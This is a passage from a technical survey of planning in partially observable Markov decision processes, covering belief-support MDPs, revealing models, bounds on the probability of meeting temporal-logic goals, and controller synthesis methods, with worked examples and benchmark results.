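The team simulated 100 flights from A to B for each of the two successful scenarios, and flew a real quadrotor over a grid projected onto the floor, with a red circle as the ground agent. The policies are correct but slow, because at each step the quadrotor chooses at random among all safe actions, including those that take it away from its next target. It often returned to A several times before reaching B. With the precise camera, it reached B sooner and with fewer returns.

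The slowness comes from both the algorithm and the goal, since "infinitely often" sets no deadline. Svoreňová and colleagues left speed to future work, but their method suggests a partial remedy. A policy that succeeds with probability 1 still does so if its action probabilities change, as long as the same actions remain possible. A designer could therefore make the quadrotor choose the most direct safe action most of the time without losing the guarantee.

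A simple calculation suggests how much this could help. Suppose a robot has to travel eight squares along a corridor, which is the distance from A to B on the 5 × 5 grid. If it moves forwards or backwards with probability 1/2 each, it arrives with probability 1, but the journey takes 64 steps on average. If it moves forwards with probability 0.9, it still arrives with probability 1, and the average falls to about ten steps.

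## Models that sometimes reveal the hidden state

Belief supports are much simpler than beliefs, but the six-state example shows that a policy based on supports can fail where another policy succeeds. Belly and colleagues looked for models in which supports are enough. They found that an algorithm can safely ignore the exact probabilities if the agent regularly learns its true state.

### The belief-support MDP

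The belief-support MDP of a POMDP has one state for each belief support. From each support, an action can lead to one next support for each possible observation. Belly and colleagues make these next supports equally likely, because almost-sure analysis depends only on which moves are possible. The agent always knows its support, so this model is fully observed, and standard algorithms solve parity goals on it in time polynomial in its size. But it can be exponentially larger than the POMDP, so the calculation takes exponential time overall.

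A support may contain states with different priorities, so it needs a priority of its own. Belly and colleagues let the largest recurring priority decide whether a run succeeds, so they give each support the largest priority among its states. This report uses the smallest recurring priority instead, so each support gets the smallest priority among its states. The belief-support MDP is sound if almost-sure success in it implies almost-sure success in the POMDP, and complete if the reverse holds.

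Belly and colleagues show with a two-state example that neither is true in general. A lamp that the agent cannot see is on at first, and at each step it burns out for good with probability 1/2. The support is {on} at the start and {on, off} afterwards. The goal is for the lamp to be on infinitely often, so "on" has priority 0 and "off" has priority 1. The support {on, off} then has priority 0, and the belief-support MDP predicts success with probability 1, although the true probability is 0.

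Using the largest priority in each support doesn't help, as other choices of priorities show:

| Priority of "on" | Priority of "off" | True probability of success | Prediction with smallest priority | Prediction with largest priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | success | failure |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | failure | success |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | success | failure |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | failure | success |

Each rule wrongly predicts success in one of the four cases and failure in another. The support {on, off} recurs forever even though the state "on" does not. After n steps the lamp is on with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the support still includes "on".

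For coBüchi goals, the belief-support MDP is sound in every POMDP. A support has priority 2 only if all its states do, so an agent that eventually stays in priority-2 supports also eventually stays in priority-2 states. But the belief-support MDP is not complete, as the second row shows.

### Weakly and strongly revealing models

A revelation is a moment when the support contains a single state. The belief then gives that state probability 1, so the support contains as much information as the belief.

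A POMDP is *weakly revealing* if, under every policy, infinitely many revelations occur with probability 1. The two-room world is an example, because an agent that keeps going returns to the hall every second step, and an agent that stops knows it is in E. Another typical case, according to Belly and colleagues, is a system that occasionally resets with a signal the agent can recognise.

A POMDP is *strongly revealing* if every possible transition has some chance of revealing the state it leads to. That is, whenever action u can lead from s to s′, there is a positive probability that it does so and produces an observation that u never produces on arriving in any other state. Each step then reveals the state with at least some fixed positive probability, so every strongly revealing model is also weakly revealing. The two-room world is not strongly revealing, because no observation distinguishes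 A from B. It would be if each room had a sign with its name that the agent noticed one time in ten.

An algorithm can check for strong revelation in polynomial time by looking at each transition. Checking for weak revelation is EXPTIME-complete, partly because revelations can be extremely rare. Belly and colleagues construct a weakly revealing model with n + 2 states in which the support works like a binary counter. The right observation lowers the count by one, and some wrong ones reset it to its maximum. The agent learns its state only when the count reaches zero, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

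Strong revelation requires observations that vary at random. Asadi and colleagues point out that a strongly revealing model is an ordinary MDP if each state always produces the same observation. The earlier method for removing noise, which replaces each state with pairs of a state and an observation, therefore destroys the property. A designer should test for strong revelation before applying that method.

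### Which goals become decidable

The table gives the results for the two classes, which hold under either priority convention.

| Problem | Weakly revealing | Strongly revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure coBüchi | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Almost-sure parity, priorities 0, 1 and 2 | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Almost-sure parity, priorities 1, 2 and 3 | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
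| Limit-sure reachability | undecidable | solvable in exponential time |

All four problems are undecidable for POMDPs in general. Asadi and colleagues proved the last entry for strongly revealing models, and Belly and colleagues proved the rest.

Weak revelation makes the belief-support MDP sound for every parity goal. If some policy succeeds almost surely in that MDP, so does one that depends only on the current support. Suppose the agent follows this second policy in the POMDP. Each time it learns that it is in state s, the probabilities of what happens next are the same. If it can reach a state with priority 0 from there, it has the same positive chance of doing so after every such revelation, so it reaches priority 0 infinitely often. This step fails in the lamp example because the chance of finding the lamp on keeps shrinking.

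Completeness is harder to prove, because a successful policy in the POMDP may use infinite memory. For priorities 0, 1 and 2, Belly and colleagues take a state s that such a policy reveals infinitely often and consider two cases:

- If an agent that knows it is in s can avoid priority 1 forever with probability 1, it can do the same in the belief-support MDP, and it succeeds there.
- If it can't, every policy has at least some fixed chance of meeting priority 1 after each revelation of s. Priority 1 therefore recurs. Since the original policy succeeds anyway, priority 0 must recur too. The belief-support MDP then contains a set of supports in which the agent can keep returning to both {s} and a support with priority 0.

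This argument fails for priorities 1, 2 and 3, because the agent always loses if priority 1 keeps recurring. One of the paper's examples works like a machine that needs to warm up. The agent can't see whether the machine is ready, and can either wait or press a button. Pressing the button has priority 2 if the machine is ready and priority 1 if it isn't. Everything else has priority 3. While the agent waits, the machine sometimes returns to its starting state, which the agent recognises. After n steps without such a return, the probability that the machine is still not ready is 2⁻ⁿ.

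In round n, the agent can wait for n uninterrupted steps before it presses the button. As with the false reports, it then succeeds with probability 1. But the belief-support MDP predicts failure, because each press leads to a support that includes an early press. No finite-memory policy succeeds.

To prove undecidability, Belly and colleagues replace the warm-up with an arbitrary probabilistic automaton that returns to the start with probability 1/2 at each step. If the automaton accepts some words with probability arbitrarily close to 1, the agent can succeed almost surely. Otherwise, every policy succeeds with probability 0. No algorithm can always tell which case holds. If the first press ends the run instead, the same construction shows that limit-sure reachability is undecidable.

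Under strong revelation, the agent sometimes learns that the machine is ready, which solves the problem. In general, suppose a successful policy can end up moving around some set of states forever. An agent that knows it is in this set can head for the state with the best priority, and with positive probability every step on the way reveals the new state. If a step doesn't, the agent acts cautiously to stay within the set until the next revelation, then tries again. A cautious policy always exists, since otherwise the original policy would eventually have left the set. This gives a successful policy in the belief-support MDP for any set of priorities.

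The result doesn't extend to games against an opponent. Belly and colleagues prove that almost-sure coBüchi goals are undecidable there even with strong revelation.

### A test for models that reveal nothing

Strong revelation can also help with POMDPs that lack it. One can change any POMDP so that each step has a small chance of revealing the new state. The agent can ignore this extra information, so if a goal is not almost-surely achievable in the changed model, it is not in the original either. Belly and colleagues call this an optimistic semantics. They suggest first checking the fully observed model, which takes polynomial time, and then the revealing one.

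Suppose the agent in the two-room world has to stop directly after the first room if it is A, and never stop if it is B. With full observation it succeeds with probability 1, so the quick check is inconclusive. In the revealing version, the agent has to guess if the first room goes unannounced, so the second check rules out almost-sure success in the original. If the goal is instead to "stop directly from A", both checks are inconclusive. The agent can wait until a visit to A is announced in the revealing version, but in the original it succeeds with probability only 1/2.

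### Comparison with deep reinforcement learning

Belly and colleagues tested their algorithm on a version of the tiger problem, a standard POMDP example. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent can open either door or listen. Listening suggests the correct side with probability 0.80 and the wrong side with probability 0.15. With probability 0.05, it reveals the tiger's position with certainty, which never happens in the original problem. Opening a door moves the agent permanently into a state of death or victory, which it recognises.

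To succeed with probability 1, the agent should listen until it gets the unmistakable signal, which takes 20 attempts on average. If the first two sounds both suggest the left, the tiger is there with probability about 0.97, but that is not enough for an almost-sure goal, so the agent should keep listening.

Belly and colleagues compared the exact algorithm with three deep reinforcement learning methods, A2C, DQN and PPO, from a standard software library. These methods received the current belief support as input and a reward of 100 for each good event and −1 for each bad one. Over 500 simulations of 500 steps each, the researchers measured how long the last bad event had gone without a good event to override it. None of the three methods matched the exact algorithm, even after moderate tuning of the rewards and settings.

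This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The plotted policies were trained for only 10,000 steps with the library's default settings. Even an agent that always listened would hear only about 500 unmistakable signals in that time. The problem has just four states, and the exact algorithm had the complete model, while the learning methods had to work from experience. The test does show that the exact method is practical for a small problem and needs no reward design.

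### Approximating the best probability

When no policy for a strongly revealing model succeeds almost surely, an algorithm can still approximate the best achievable probability of success to any desired accuracy in exponential time, as Asadi and colleagues show. They also prove that some policy always attains this best probability exactly. Limit-sure and almost-sure success therefore coincide, since a policy that attains a best probability of 1 succeeds almost surely.

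Their method first uses the algorithm of Belly and colleagues to find the set X of states from which an agent that knew where it was could succeed with probability 1. It then approximates the highest probability of belief-reachability for X, meaning that the agent at some point knows for certain which state of X it is in.

The agent's best probability of success equals the belief-reachability probability. It is at least as high because an agent that learns it is in a state of X can switch to a policy that succeeds from there with probability 1. It is also no higher. Under any policy, each run settles into an end component with probability 1, and if the run succeeds, the smallest priority in this set of states is even. Asadi and colleagues prove that an agent that knew it was in any of these states could keep visiting all of them with probability 1, so they all belong to X. The model will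 eventually reveal one of them, so almost every successful run includes a moment when the agent knows it is in X.

Without revelations, the middle step fails. Suppose that pressing the button too early breaks the warm-up machine forever, and the agent gets no information. The machine has to warm up again after each successful press, and the agent must press successfully infinitely often. By waiting longer each round, the agent can make its total risk as small as it likes, but never zero. The successful runs settle into a good end component, but no policy can stay there with probability 1. If the machine sometimes signaled that it was ready, the agent could wait for the signal.

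To approximate belief-reachability, Asadi and colleagues consider *reliable* actions, those that don't lower the best achievable probability. Choosing only reliable actions is not enough, because the agent might postpone progress forever. If it chooses among them at random, however, then within |S| + 2 steps it has a probability of at least

q = δ² · (δ / |A|)^|S|

of knowing that it is in X or in a state from which X is out of reach. Here δ is the smallest positive probability in the model and |A| is the number of actions. The agent therefore finishes with probability 1, having lost nothing on the way, so this policy is optimal. The bound also gives a finite number of steps T after which the chance of being unfinished is negligible. The algorithm covers the space of beliefs with a fine grid and works backwards from step T, rounding each new belief to a nearby grid point.

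These bounds are far too large to use directly. The tiger problem has |S| = 4, |A| = 3 and δ = 0.05, so q is about 2 · 10⁻¹⁰. For an error of 0.01 in each part of the calculation, T is about 140 billion steps and the grid has more than 10⁴⁰ points, although the agent needs only 20 steps on average. Asadi and colleagues leave practical use to future work. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) extends the approach to long-run average rewards, for which approximating the best value is EXPTIME-complete.

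Revelation helps much less with short deadlines. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, prove that maximising total reward over a fixed number of steps remains PSPACE-hard in strongly revealing models. Their proof uses a model that reveals the state half the time. The agent may still see no revelation before the deadline, and an optimal plan has to cover that case.

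### How realistic the assumption is

Revealing models suit sensors that sometimes report nothing but are never wrong. In Chen and Liew (2023), *Intermittently Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a remote sensor sends the exact state over a wireless channel that loses some messages, so each message that arrives reveals the state. The 2026 paper on long-run averages describes a system with several variables, each with its own sensor that reports either the exact value or nothing. If the sensors fail independently, there is always some chance that they all work at once. With ten sensors that each work 90% of the time, this happens in about 35% of steps. If each works half the time, it happens in about one step in a thousand, but the model is still strongly revealing.

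The assumption fits noisy sensors badly. The thermometer in the two-room world reads "warm" more often in A than in B, but no reading proves which room the agent is in. A sensor that reported the wrong room once in a million readings would not provide revelations either, although it would be more useful in practice than one that was never wrong but almost never gave a reading. Belly and colleagues conjecture that revelations are common in practice but leave the question to future work.

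Some models are tractable even without unmistakable signals. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which an agent that knows its current state can always work out the next one from its action and the observation. The paper gives an algorithm that approximates the highest probability of reaching a target in any such model. The tiger problem without unmistakable signals qualifies if opening a door ends the run, because the tiger doesn't move. The two-room world doesn't qualify, because an agent that leaves the hall no longer knows where it is.

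### Whether the product still reveals its state

Belly et al. and Asadi et al. both assign priorities directly to the model's states. For most LTL goals, the priorities belong to the product of the model and an automaton, so the product must be revealing. For example, a sign reading "room A" reveals the agent's position but may not reveal its progress toward the goal.

The next table tests this on the two-room world, with and without the signs that the agent notices one time in ten. It assumes that E also announces the automaton's state. As Belly and colleagues note for the tiger problem, announcing a state that the agent can never leave doesn't make the goal any easier. (The entries follow from the definitions and are not published results.)

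| Goal | Product without signs | Product with signs |
|---|---|---|
| G F a: enter A infinitely often | weakly revealing | strongly revealing |
| F a ∧ F b: enter both rooms | neither | weakly revealing |
| G F a ∧ G F b: keep visiting both rooms | neither | weakly revealing |
| Stop at some point if the first room is A, otherwise never stop | neither | neither |

For G F a, the automaton records only whether the agent is in A now. The product therefore has the same states as the model, apart from their names, and is just as revealing.

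For F a ∧ F b, an agent that keeps going can be certain it has finished only if there are signs and it has seen both names. Even with signs, the product is not strongly revealing, because the observation "hall" fits several stages of progress. For the patrol goal, a sign for A always reveals the full state, because after any visit to A the automaton is in the state where B is needed next. A sign for B does not always reveal the full state, because the visit may or may not have completed a round.

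For the last goal, the automaton must keep a permanent record of the first room. The agent misses the first sign with probability 0.9 and cannot learn from later signs what it missed. It then has to guess, so its best probability of success is 0.1 + 0.9 · 1/2 = 0.55. If the product were strongly revealing, the agent could continue until it learned which room came first, and would succeed with probability 1. An algorithm that wrongly assumed the product was strongly revealing would return 1 instead of 0.55.

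Signs can therefore leave the product only weakly revealing. This matters most for goals that need priorities 1, 2 and 3, such as "keep visiting A and B, and enter D only finitely often". The theorems for strongly revealing models may not cover this goal, even when the original model is strongly revealing.

The difficulty disappears if the agent can always see the labels, because adding the automaton's state to each observation then gives it no new information. Whenever the model's state is revealed, the agent knows both that state and the automaton's, so the product of a strongly revealing model is also strongly revealing. If the labels are hidden, a designer could add a record of the agent's progress that the agent can sometimes read, such as a log of every room it has entered.

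## Approximating the highest probability of success

Most models are not strongly revealing, and many useful goals cannot be achieved with probability 1. The designer then wants a policy with the highest possible probability of success, and an estimate of that probability. No algorithm can approximate it for every POMDP, so practical methods compute bounds. Any policy with a known chance of success gives a lower bound. Solving an easier problem, such as one in which the agent observes more, gives an upper bound. The two are easy to confuse, and an influential method from 2020 turns out to give only an upper bound for some goals.

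### Reaching a place where the agent can succeed forever

If the agent can see the state, it only has to reach a suitable part of the model. As explained earlier, every run settles with probability 1 into an end component, which is a set of states that each have at least one permitted action. These actions never lead out of the set, and they let the agent get from any state in it to any other.

An agent in an end component can visit all of the component's states infinitely often by taking the permitted actions in turn. An end component is therefore accepting if its smallest priority is even. The highest probability of meeting the goal equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component.

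The rest is a standard calculation. Let V(s) be the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component from state s. It is 1 inside these components, and elsewhere

V(s) = max over actions u of Σ T(s, u)(s′) · V(s′), summed over s′.

Value iteration starts with V = 0 outside the components and applies this equation repeatedly, so V rises towards the correct values. Linear programming computes these values exactly in polynomial time. For G F a in the two-room world, the states H, A and B form an accepting end component under "go". The agent starts inside this component, so V(H) is 1.

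An accepting end component can lie inside a larger one that is not accepting. Suppose a robot can walk anywhere in a building or stand still, and its goal is to stay in room C from some point on. The whole building is an end component, but only room C is an accepting one. A program therefore has to check the smaller end components inside the largest ones as well.

### Point-based value iteration

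Bouton and colleagues extended this reduction to POMDPs in 2020. They combine the model with a deterministic automaton and find the end components as if the agent could see both the model state and the automaton state. A success state is a pair of model state and automaton state in an accepting end component. The run ends with a reward of 1 when the agent enters a success state. Rewards are not discounted, so the expected reward is the probability of reaching a success state.

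Only the last step takes account of partial observation, because the agent now has to reach a success state using its belief. The paper's theorem states that

U*(b) = max Pr(φ from b),

where b is a belief over pairs and U*(b) is the highest expected reward from b. It adds that the policies that maximise the reward correspond one to one to the policies that maximise the probability of φ.

The method approximates U* with alpha vectors, each of which lists the probability that one fixed plan succeeds from each hidden state. Suppose one plan succeeds with probability 1 from room A and 0.2 from room B, and another with probability 0.4 from A and 0.9 from B. If the belief assigns probability 1/2 to each room, the plans succeed with probability 0.6 and 0.65, so the second is better. If it assigns 0.8 to A, they succeed with probability 0.84 and 0.5, so the first is better. The value of a belief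 is the highest average, weighted by the belief, that any of the vectors gives.

The number of possible plans grows too fast to list them all, so point-based methods keep only the plans that are best for a sample of beliefs. Bouton and colleagues use SARSOP, a program that concentrates on beliefs an agent is likely to meet if it acts well. SARSOP maintains a lower and an upper bound on U* and stops when the gap between them is small enough.

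The method handled a rock-sampling problem with 12,545 states in 87 seconds. The robot had to collect a good rock, reach the exit and never pick up a bad rock, and the lower bound on its probability of success was 0.979. On a drone problem with only 2,402 states, the method took about three and a half hours and ran out of memory before reaching the intended precision. The drone had to cross a 7 × 7 grid without flying over a ground agent, which could be in many places when it was out of view. As in the earlier robot experiments, the amount of uncertainty mattered more than the number of states.

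Bouton and colleagues write that unlimited computing time would give any desired precision. The undecidability results described earlier show that this can't be true of every POMDP. In practice, though, the gap often closes, as it did in most of their tests.

### When each state can be won but the belief cannot

A small example shows a more serious problem with the theorem. Suppose every action in the hall leads to room A or room B with probability 1/2 each, and the door then locks. The rooms look the same, but in A the action "left" is harmless and "right" drops the agent into a pit, while in B the effects are reversed. The agent's goal is never to fall.

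An agent that knew it was in A could choose "left" forever, and one that knew it was in B could choose "right" forever. Both rooms are therefore success states. The agent is certain to enter one of them, so U* is 1. But it has to choose its first action there without knowing which room it is in, so it falls with probability 1/2, and the best probability of success is 1/2.

The error comes from ending the run as soon as the agent enters a success state. A success state guarantees success only if the agent can see which state it is in from then on. Zhou and colleagues made this objection in May 2026 and called it the common policy issue, meaning that one policy has to work for every state the agent might be in.

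Part of the theorem still holds. Every successful run ends up in an accepting end component with probability 1, so the probability of reaching one is at least the probability of success. U* is therefore an upper bound on the probability of success if the program finds all accepting end components. The bound is exact for reachability, reaching while avoiding, sequencing and coverage, because once the automaton enters "done", nothing the agent does can change the outcome.

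Bouton and colleagues' experiments did not expose the problem. Most of their goals were of these kinds. The other two were safety goals, never to pick up a bad rock and never to enter a certain square. The robot can achieve the first by standing still, whatever the rocks are like. The probability of achieving the second is 0, because the robot slips at random and will eventually enter the square. None of the goals required the agent to do something infinitely often.

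Zhou and colleagues illustrate the issue with a recurrence goal, G F(s₂ ∨ s₃). Their model has two actions, a and c, and two accepting end components. An agent that sees the state succeeds in {s₀, s₃} by alternating a and c, and in {s₂, s₅} by always choosing a.

No policy can succeed with probability 1 if the agent might be in either s₀ or s₃. The agent needs c to make progress from s₀, but taking c in s₃ leads to a state the agent can never leave. The other component does not have this problem, because a is the right action in both of its states. Giving all four states a reward of 1 makes a and c look equally good at the start, although only c is optimal. This mistake can therefore lead to a bad policy as well as an inflated estimate.

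### A reported probability of 1 and an actual probability of 0

Zhou and colleagues also built a nine-state toy problem in which the consequences are as bad as possible. The agent can go left, right or down. It must visit s₃ or s₈ infinitely often and never enter s₂ or s₇:

G F(s₃ ∨ s₈) ∧ G ¬(s₂ ∨ s₇).

The older method directs the agent to s₃ and reports a success probability of 1. The agent knows for certain that it has arrived, but it has to rely on its observations afterwards, so it can't succeed from s₃ with probability 1 as an agent that saw every state could.

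The older method ends the run at s₃, so its solver does not plan properly for what follows. The only actions its alpha vectors give for continuing are "right" and "down", but the agent needs "left" to get any further. When Zhou and colleagues let the agent continue with this policy, its probability of success was 0.

Their own planner passes through s₃. It chooses right, down, down, left and down, which leads to s₈ with probability 0.8 and to the forbidden state s₇ with probability 0.2. From s₈, an agent can succeed with probability 1 by alternating between right and down, so the policy succeeds with probability at least 0.8.

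### Counting only what a single policy can win

Zhou and colleagues replace success states with winning supports. A set Θ of pairs is a winning support if a single policy based on the belief support succeeds with probability 1 from every pair in Θ. In the rooms with pits, {A} and {B} are winning supports but {A, B} is not.

An agent can use a winning support Θ even if it isn't sure that its hidden state is in Θ. It acts as if the state were in Θ. The state is in Θ with probability b(Θ), the total belief in Θ, and in that case the agent succeeds with probability 1. Its overall probability of success is therefore at least b(Θ).

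Different winning supports may need different policies, so adding their probabilities can overstate the chance of success. One of the paper's examples has a belief over s₃, s₄, s₅ and s₆. Action a wins from s₃ and s₄, and c wins from s₆. If the belief assigns the four states probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.35, the three winnable states have a total probability of 0.90. But the agent has to choose between a and c, so it can guarantee a success probability of only 0.55 with a or 0.35 with c.

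The reward for a belief is therefore the largest b(Θ) for any winning support Θ inside the belief support, or 0 if there is none. If the whole belief support is winning, the reward is 1. The agent collects the reward once, when it commits to a winning support. The paper's main bound is

max Pr(φ) ≥ max E[max b(Θ)],

where the expectation is over the belief b at which the agent commits, the outer maximum on the right is over policies and the inner one is over winning supports. In the rooms with pits, the bound is 1/2, which is exact. If the agent could read the thermometer once before choosing, a warm reading would raise the belief in A to 0.8, and a cold one would do the same for B, so the bound would be 0.8.

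To find winning supports, the method uses the belief-support MDP described earlier. This model can be exponentially large, so Zhou and colleagues keep only the supports that include at least one success state. They then look for end components of this smaller model and test each one:

- If one of its supports contains only target pairs, every support in the component is winning. The agent can return to that support infinitely often, and each time it is certain to be in a target pair.
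- Otherwise, the algorithm follows the hidden state and the support together. The component passes if, from every possible combination, the hidden state can still reach a part of the model where it visits target pairs forever.

The second test prevents errors like the earlier one with the lamp that burns out. The support {on, off} fails the test because a lamp that is off can never be on again.

### Searching for a good moment to commit

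The planner then has to steer the agent towards beliefs with a high reward. Zhou and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, as Xuan and Wang did for goals about beliefs. After a history h, the search tries the action u with the highest value of

V(h, u) + c · √(log N(h) / N(h, u)).

Here V(h, u) is the average result of u so far, and N(h) and N(h, u) count how often the search has reached h and tried u there. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight.

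Each simulation follows one hidden state. The program also uses the history to track the exact belief support, because a sample of simulated states may miss an unlikely one, and the agent might then seem certain of something that is only probable.

For each winning support Θ inside the current belief support, the search has an extra action that commits to Θ. A simulation that takes this action ends with a result of 1 if its hidden state is in Θ, and 0 otherwise. Over many simulations, the average result approaches b(Θ), the probability that the current belief assigns to Θ, so the search can compare committing now with gathering more information. In one example from the paper, the agent could commit immediately and guarantee a success probability of 0.1, but one more action raises its belief in the winning state to 0.73.

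The designer can stop the search at any time and still have a policy with a guaranteed probability of success, but the guarantee may be far too low. With the earlier goal of making infinitely many reports, none of them false, the agent can bring its probability of success as close to 1 as desired, but it always faces some risk from future reports. There are no winning supports, so the method guarantees only a probability of 0. An agent that could see its progress would never make a false report, so the method of Bouton and colleagues gives an upper bound of 1, which doesn't narrow the range either.

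### Benchmark results

Zhou and colleagues tested the planner on three families of models, with 30,000 simulations before each step. The table gives the probabilities they report, in order of increasing model size.

| Model | Goal | Sizes | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Reach A and never enter B | 60 and 92 states | 0.254, 0.247 |
| Hallway | Reach C and stay there | 60 and 92 states | 0.707, 0.464 |
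| Rock sample | Sample a good rock, then exit, and never sample a bad one | 4 × 4, 5 × 5, 7 × 7 | 0.453, 0.326, 0.180 |
| Rock sample | Reach a good rock and stay there | 4 × 4, 5 × 5, 7 × 7 | 0.469, 0.455, 0.003 |
| Grid | Reach goal 1 and avoid traps | 10 × 10, 50 × 50, 100 × 100, 120 × 120 | 0.689, 0.334, 0.272, 0.000 |
| Grid | After any visit to goal 2, reach goal 1, and avoid traps | same four | 1.000 each time |
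| Grid | Visit goal 1 infinitely often and avoid traps | same four | 0.726, 0.530, 0.308, 0.058 |

Even on the largest grid, finding the winning supports and planning each took at most about three minutes on a single processor thread, far less than the exponential worst case suggests. The number of success states strongly affected the running time. In the 7 × 7 rock-sample model, finding the winning supports took 105 seconds for the goal of sampling a rock and leaving, but 0.2 seconds for the goal of staying at a rock, because the relevant states lie in a small part of the model.

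On the 50 × 50 grid, the planner scored 0.530 on visiting goal 1 infinitely often and 0.334 on visiting it once, even though visiting it infinitely often is harder and can't have a higher maximum probability of success. The automaton for the harder goal has two states and the one for the easier goal has three, so the products have 5,000 and 7,500 states. Zhou and colleagues explain that the larger product needs more simulations and a deeper search to reach the same quality.

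The low score is therefore due to the search, not the goal. Every run that satisfies the harder goal also satisfies the easier one, so the policy that scored 0.530 on the harder goal scores at least 0.530 on the easier one. A designer can correct the low score by using that policy, without searching again.

The goal may still be achievable on the largest grid despite its score of 0, because each simulation there stops after 250 steps. Crossing a 120 × 120 grid from corner to corner takes 238 moves, or about 300 attempts when one in five fails, so a simulation may end before the agent can reach a distant goal. The perfect scores for the response goal took about a quarter of a second each to compute. They may be another case of a goal being met trivially, since an agent that never visits goal 2 satisfies the response goal without having to respond.

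For goals that end at a definite step, the older method is often the better choice because it is correct and gives both upper and lower bounds. On its own 4 × 4 version of rock sampling, it estimated the highest probability of collecting a good rock, leaving, and avoiding bad rocks at about 0.744. The robots in the two papers have different sensors, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.453 in the table. But with only the lower bound of 0.453, a designer can't tell whether the task is hard or the search has failed.

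### Optimising a controller with limited memory

Another approach fixes the number of memory states and looks for the best policy of that size, without using beliefs. Such a policy turns the product into a finite Markov chain, as explained earlier, so solving linear equations gives the policy's exact probability of success.

*Formal Methods for Control Synthesis in Partially Observed Environments* (Sharan, 2014) improves such a controller by gradient ascent. The controller chooses its next action and memory state at random, and the method adjusts the probabilities in small steps that raise the chance of success. This works only while the set of possible moves stays the same, because a move with any positive probability can change the recurrent classes. Sharan gives an example with two states, one of which the agent must eventually leave for good. The controller succeeds with probability 1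 if it never takes a certain action, but with probability 0 if it gives that action any positive probability, because the run then keeps returning to the state it must leave. Gradient ascent can't reach this improvement, because the chance of success stays at 0 until the action's probability is exactly 0.

Sharan therefore uses a separate search to decide which moves to allow. It rules out dangerous actions based only on the latest observation, so it can miss valid controllers. In one test, a robot had to patrol both ends of a corridor without entering a stairwell in the middle of one side. In a corridor three squares wide, the robot has to use several past observations to make sure it is on the far side before it passes the stairwell. The search found no controller for this corridor, although one exists. It did find one when the corridor was at least four squares wide.

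In a second test, the robot had to reach either of two squares and stay there, avoiding danger on the way. With full observation, it could reach either square safely with probability 1. With noisy observations, the probability fell to 0.974 for one square because the route there passes close to dangerous squares. It remained 1.000 for the other, so the best controller goes to that one.

More memory can improve a patrol even when success is certain. In a wider version of the corridor, every controller the method found succeeded with probability 1, but those with more memory states completed rounds more often. A controller with little memory relies on random moves to reach both ends eventually. With two memory states, it can store which end it is heading for.

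*Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications* (Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick, 2020) describes a method that improves a controller one memory state at a time. When no such change helps, the method searches for beliefs where a new memory state would do better and adds a few to the controller. This can improve the controller past a point where gradient ascent would get stuck, but it doesn't guarantee the best controller.

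To handle goals such as "enter D only finitely often", Ahmadi and colleagues divide the memory states into two groups. The controller may enter D while it is in the first group. Once it moves to the second group, it can't go back, and after it visits a target state there, it must never enter D again. This switch resembles the "commit" action that turned a parity goal into a Büchi goal.

The rule is stricter than necessary because it has to hold for every target state, even those the controller would never visit in the second group. It can therefore exclude good controllers or leave none. The method also maximises the discounted number of visits to target states rather than the probability of success, so it can favour a controller that visits them early over one that is more likely to succeed.

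Choosing the right amount of memory remains a problem for all these methods. In the nine-state toy problem, Zhou and colleagues found that no deterministic controller with a single memory state has any chance of success. In the starting state, "left" leaves the agent where it is and "down" breaks the rules. "Right" leads to s₁, where the controller receives the same observation, so it chooses "right" again and stays there forever. A larger controller might succeed, but no algorithm can determine in general how many memory states a task needs, and no finite number is enough for the goal of making infinitely many true reports.

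### Reinforcement learning on the product

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, using rewards. *Model-based motion planning in POMDPs with temporal logic specifications* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the product of a POMDP and a limit-deterministic automaton. The agent is given the model's probabilities instead of learning them, and uses them to update its belief. A neural network learns to estimate the future reward of each action from the current belief.

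Their experiments show how easily a reward can misrepresent a goal. A robot on a 10 × 10 grid had to keep visiting both a and b. Its automaton has one target state for arrivals at a and another for arrivals at b. The usual reward pays 1 for every arrival in either target state, so the robot went to a and stayed there.

This was the best policy for that reward. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, a reward at every step is worth 19 in total. If a and b were ten steps apart, walking between them would earn a reward only every tenth step, for a total of about 1.5. The team first solved this problem with SARSOP, so the failure wasn't due to poor learning. They then gave the reward only when the automaton moved to a different target state, and the robot alternated between a and b.

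Li, Cai and colleagues used a more general remedy for the neural network. The program keeps a list of the target sets the agent has not yet visited in the current round. It rewards only visits to sets on the list, removes each set after a visit and refills the list when it is empty. Training on a model with 100 states took 8,000 episodes of 500 steps and lasted almost 14 hours. The trained robot visited both places repeatedly in the run the paper shows.

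The paper gives no bound on the probability of success. The policy at least approximately maximises discounted reward, but a high reward doesn't guarantee that the robot will patrol forever. For fully observed models, the average-reward method of *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* avoids this problem, and *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also takes this approach. Under partial observation, maximising even a perfect reward is undecidable too. Zhou and colleagues plan to extend their certified rewards to agents that must learn without a model.

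A designer can also test a finished policy by simulation, but this works better for some goals than for others. Bouton and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of one of their policies and found a success rate of about 0.90, which matched the calculated lower bound. With that many runs, the standard error is 0.003. Their goal was to visit two places while avoiding a third, so each success happened at a definite step. No finite simulation can show that a robot will visit a place infinitely often. But if the robot's entire belief support is winning, the designer can stop the simulation and count the run as a success, provided the robot then switches to the policy that wins from that support.

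## Goals on finite runs and hostile environments

Many tasks should end, and infinite runs describe them poorly. A delivery robot, for example, should drop off its parcels and then report that it has finished. LTLf is a version of LTL for finite runs. Its formulas look almost the same as LTL formulas, but De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that some of them mean something quite different when a run has a last step.

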